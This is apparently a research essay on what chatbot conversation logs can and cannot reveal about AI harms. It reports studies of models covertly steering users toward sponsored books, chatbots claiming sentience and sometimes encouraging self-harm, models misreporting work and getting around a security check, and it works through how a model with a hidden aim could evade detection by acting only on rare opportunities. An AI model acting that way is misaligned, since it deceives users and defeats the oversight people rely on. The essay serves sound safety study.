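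They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere under different standing instructions. When none of the instructions in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the forecasts of its highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. This is a modest improvement. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question also may not match what it would do as an agent.

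Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, so a new tool or an unforeseen trigger would undermine the forecast. The forecast also depends on the ten riskiest test prompts being typical of the more extreme ones that the test didn't include. If one prompt in a million contains a phrase that triggers a completely different behaviour, a line fitted to the other prompts will not predict it.

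Companies could use Jones and colleagues' method to learn more from the conversations they already hold. Replaying a conversation once shows only whether the model failed that time. Generating hundreds of replies to the most worrying conversations would show which ones nearly went wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use, but their largest extrapolation covered a factor of 1,000, and they did not check it against billions of real conversations.

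Outsiders have fewer options, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only a model's replies. It estimates the chance of a rare event from a series of less rare ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten of those produces a very long reply, and one in ten of those an enormous one, the chance of an enormous reply is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations.

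Length is easy to measure in steps, but it is less clear what would count as halfway to a lie or a threat. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities they report do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

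## Harms that conversation records do not show

A larger sample helps researchers find rare failures only if those failures leave a trace in the conversation. Even a company that graded every conversation perfectly could miss other harms. For example, someone who buys a product on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the advice was slanted, and no transcript can show how lonely a person would have been without the chatbot.

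### Influence that users don't notice

Several companies have begun testing sponsored content in chatbots' answers, which gives them a reason to have a model favour some products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people would notice a model doing this. They had 2,012 frequent eBook readers browse a catalogue of real Kindle titles and choose one to receive. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

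Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| How participants encountered sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| A search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
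| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers asked participants which books the system had favoured and used the share of correct answers as the detection score. Participants who had noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3 per cent reported any bias when the chatbot was openly persuasive, and 14.6 per cent when it had instructions to hide its intent. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as they did with the search page.

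The harm in this case was small. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. Slanted advice about a loan or a medicine could do much more harm.

The models were following the researchers' instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that they have an agenda of their own. It does count against the modest claim that models don't mistreat the people they work for, because models from five developers covertly steered users on someone else's instructions. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models. The low detection rates also weaken premise 2 of the optimistic argument, that a disposition to act against users would have produced visible failures by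 now, because most users would probably not notice if a model favoured some product or cause.

A grader that reads one transcript at a time would probably miss this bias too, because warm praise for a book looks the same whether or not anyone paid for it. The bias shows only when someone compares many conversations. Auditors could send a chatbot thousands of identical requests, change only which product has a sponsor or which answer would benefit the developer, and see whether the recommendations change. They could test political advice by changing only what the user says about their own views. Auditors would also need to see the standing instructions companies give their models, to tell whose aim the model was serving.

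### Delusions that build over months

Anthropic's researchers graded each of their 1.5 million chats separately, so they could not follow a belief that grew from one chat to the next. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers long chat histories from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 250 conversations per person. Because the median conversation had only 14 messages, many would look unremarkable in a random sample.

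One user asked a chatbot for a ritual message to preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another and kept revising it. The chatbot told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Someone who read only one of these conversations might take it for a game.

The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model label the whole collection. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and in 37.5 per cent they described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

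Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 per cent. They also encouraged some users' violent thoughts, though the paper gives the share as 17 per cent in one passage and a third in others. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

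These percentages are rough. In a test on 560 messages, Gemini's labels matched the majority of human reviewers 77.9 per cent of the time. Gemini also labelled 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but only 82 of them did when two researchers checked. (The figures for suicidal and violent thoughts include only messages that people had confirmed.)

The sample is a bigger limitation. Moore and colleagues found participants through a survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists who had covered their cases, and excluded chat histories that showed no signs of delusion. Most of the chats were with one older model, GPT-4o. The histories can show how a delusional spiral develops, but not how many ChatGPT users go through one.

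In 18 of the 19 histories, the chatbots claimed to have feelings or be sentient. Such similar claims to different users could suggest an agenda, but the chatbots may have been agreeing with their users. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and people who believe this are especially likely to end up in a study of delusions. Researchers could check by applying the same labels to equally long histories from people who reported no harm, and recording who raised the subject first.

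To measure how often people deteriorate in this way, a company would have to link each account's conversations over many months, which is more intrusive than grading each conversation separately. It could start with users who volunteer. Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities.

Surveys can follow people over time without anyone reading their chats. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But people whose social lives are already shrinking may turn to chatbots more, so a survey like this can't fully separate the effects of chatbot companionship from its causes.

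### What would have happened without the chatbot

The effect of a chatbot on someone's loneliness is the difference between how lonely they are and how lonely they would have been without it. Conversation logs contain evidence only about the first. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve the problem, because

difference between the groups = effect of heavier use + difference that would exist anyway

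Conversation logs could look the same whether heavy chatbot use made people lonelier or less lonely. For example, heavy users might average 50 on a loneliness scale and light users 42. If the heavy users would have scored 49 with light use, the extra use made them slightly lonelier, and most of the gap has other causes. If they would have scored 55, the extra use made them much less lonely.

Researchers can assign people to groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average before the experiment begins. In 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with different configurations of ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant differences between the groups in loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence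 or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

Fang and colleagues did not assign how much participants used the chatbot, so their trial cannot establish that heavy use harmed them. Lonely people may have talked to it more, a problem that comparisons based on logs share. Everyone in the trial also used ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare versions of it but could not compare having a chatbot with not having one. OpenAI's related work, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), added automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users, but neither could provide a comparison with people who had no chatbot.

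In a later experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and wider well-being did not change significantly.

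Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. When they went without it, some asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues. A grader reading their earlier conversations would have seen someone ask for a recipe and get a good one. If ChatGPT made these people lonelier, it did so through replies that were individually harmless. The loneliness would be a real harm to users, but not mistreatment by the model.

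The result is less certain than a randomised design might suggest. About 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in other ways. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results. Participants also knew how long they had to give up AI, and those who expected a break to help may have reported that it did. Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably excluded the people who rely on it most.

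Giving up AI did not reduce loneliness more for people who had used it for longer each day than for lighter users. If heavy use caused loneliness, as the correlation in the earlier trial might suggest, heavy users should have benefited more from stopping. People with older accounts did benefit more, perhaps because ChatGPT had become a bigger part of their routines.

Some experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a randomly assigned student or other peer every day helped more than texting a companion chatbot. A chatbot can be better company than a video and still be worse company than a person, so the results depend heavily on the choice of control group.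 In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played Wordle and other word games, so the study compared Replika with another pastime rather than with a friend.

Companies could measure many of the harms that conversation records miss by extending the A/B tests they already run, such as OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update. They could ask consenting users about their sleep, friendships and state of mind for several months after a change. It would be wrong to give vulnerable people a version known to be worse, but a company that introduces a safeguard gradually can choose at random who gets it first and compare them with users still waiting for it.

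### Use that nobody studies

An analysis of conversation logs covers only the logs that someone keeps and examines. OpenAI's failure rates, for example, come from a sample from which Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts and products that other companies build on its models. Some business customers also have no-retention terms, under which the AI company doesn't store their requests or the model's replies after processing. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, may never receive the conversations.

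The missing use can matter more than the size of the sample suggests. If a share u of all conversations goes unobserved, the overall failure rate is

(1 − u) × observed rate + u × unobserved rate

Suppose 30 per cent of conversations are unobserved, and the model misleads people in 0.1 per cent of the observed ones. If it misleads people ten times as often in the unobserved conversations, the overall rate is 0.37 per cent, nearly four times the observed rate. Without any assumption about the unobserved conversations, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.07 to 30.07 per cent. People reject the upper figure because of what they assume about the unobserved conversations, and collecting more of the same public chats wouldn't test those assumptions.

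Counting the missing use could raise or lower the rate. A bank that uses a model to sort invoices can test it on that one task and check the results, so it may see fewer failures than ChatGPT's users do. But a business may also give an agent access to its payments or customer records, which would make each failure more harmful. People who run open-weight models can remove the safety training, and the developer can't recall a faulty copy.

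Researchers can read an open-weight model's whole chain of thought and examine its internal activity, which companies usually don't let outsiders do with models like ChatGPT or Claude. But researchers lack a record of what people ask open-weight models to do. Volunteers could provide one by donating their conversations, which researchers could then replay with several models.

Businesses could run a grader on their own computers and share only the number of conversations checked and the number flagged, so no customer data would leave the company. To make the counts comparable, they would need to use the same grader and definitions, and check a sample of the flags by hand. Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls from products built on Claude shows that an AI company can also analyse at least some business traffic in aggregate. A similar study could measure how often the agent did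 something its user had forbidden.

### Models that hide their intent

A model might also behave well because it expects people to notice misconduct. Models can often recognise tests, but a model could expect this even when it doesn't think it is being tested, if it has learned that companies keep logs and retrain models that cause trouble. In that case, its good behaviour would be weak evidence of good intentions, because a model with a hidden aim would behave the same way.

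Bayes' rule makes the point more precise. After a clean record, the probability that a model has a hidden aim is

P(aim | clean) = P(clean | aim) × P(aim) / P(clean)

Suppose we start 90 per cent confident that a model has no hidden aim. We give a 9 per cent chance that it has one but is careless, and so would probably have revealed it by now, and a 1 per cent chance that it has one and is careful, and so would probably have kept it hidden.

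| Kind of model | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden aim | 90% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Hidden aim, careless | 9% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Hidden aim, careful | 1% | 95% | 1.0% |

The clean record lowers the total probability of a hidden aim from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, almost entirely by ruling out careless models. The probability of a careful model with a hidden aim hardly changes. It now accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining risk, and more years of clean records would not reduce it much.

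Optimists can reply that no model could be so careful. It would have to hide its aim from people writing in many languages, from people trying to trick it, and in conversations that run to hundreds of messages. Let s be the chance that it gives itself away in a conversation, and suppose that someone recognises only one such slip in 1,000. With N conversations, the chance that nobody catches it is about

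e^(−N × s / 1,000)

If ChatGPT has 1.2 billion conversations a week, a model with a hidden aim would need to reveal it in fewer than one in about 23 billion conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of keeping it hidden for a week. For the same chance over a year, the rate would need to be below one in about 1.2 trillion. People can't keep secrets that consistently, and today's models make mistakes far more often on much easier tasks.

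The volume of conversations is a strong argument against a model that is constantly plotting, but a weaker one against a model that acts on a hidden aim only when it sees a good opportunity. Helping someone with a cover letter requires no concealment, because a model would help whether or not it had a hidden aim. Concealment is tested only in conversations where the model could gain something by misbehaving. If one conversation in a million is like that, the number of relevant conversations falls from 1.2 billion to 1,200 a week. A model that revealed its aim in 0.004 per cent of those would have about a 95 per cent chance of going a week without revealing it.

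Researchers also cannot learn from chat records, however many they collect, how a model would use an ability it had in none of those chats, such as copying itself to another computer.

Current models would probably struggle to hide a larger aim, because they leave so much evidence of ordinary misconduct. Their chains of thought often contradict what they tell users, OpenAI's long-running model wrote that it was getting around a security check, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans in tens of thousands of messages. This inference isn't conclusive, because researchers can only learn from the misconduct they have found. It may also weaken with time, because GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

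The most useful missing number is the chance that a model with a hidden aim would produce a clean record. Researchers could estimate it by training several models to pursue a secret goal, such as favouring one company's products, and mixing them with ordinary models. Auditors would then try to identify the models with the secret goal from conversation logs alone. If they nearly always succeeded, a clean record would be much stronger evidence than it is now that a model has no hidden aim. The planted goals would have to be as well hidden as one that a model developed in training, which is hard to guarantee.

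Researchers could also use existing logs to compare how often a model misreports its work when users can check it immediately, for instance by running the code, and when they cannot, using tasks of similar difficulty. If the model lied mainly when users could not check, that would suggest its honesty depended on the risk of being caught. It would not prove a hidden aim, since training with graders that missed the same lies could produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need experiments in which lying served some further goal but did not improve the model's score.
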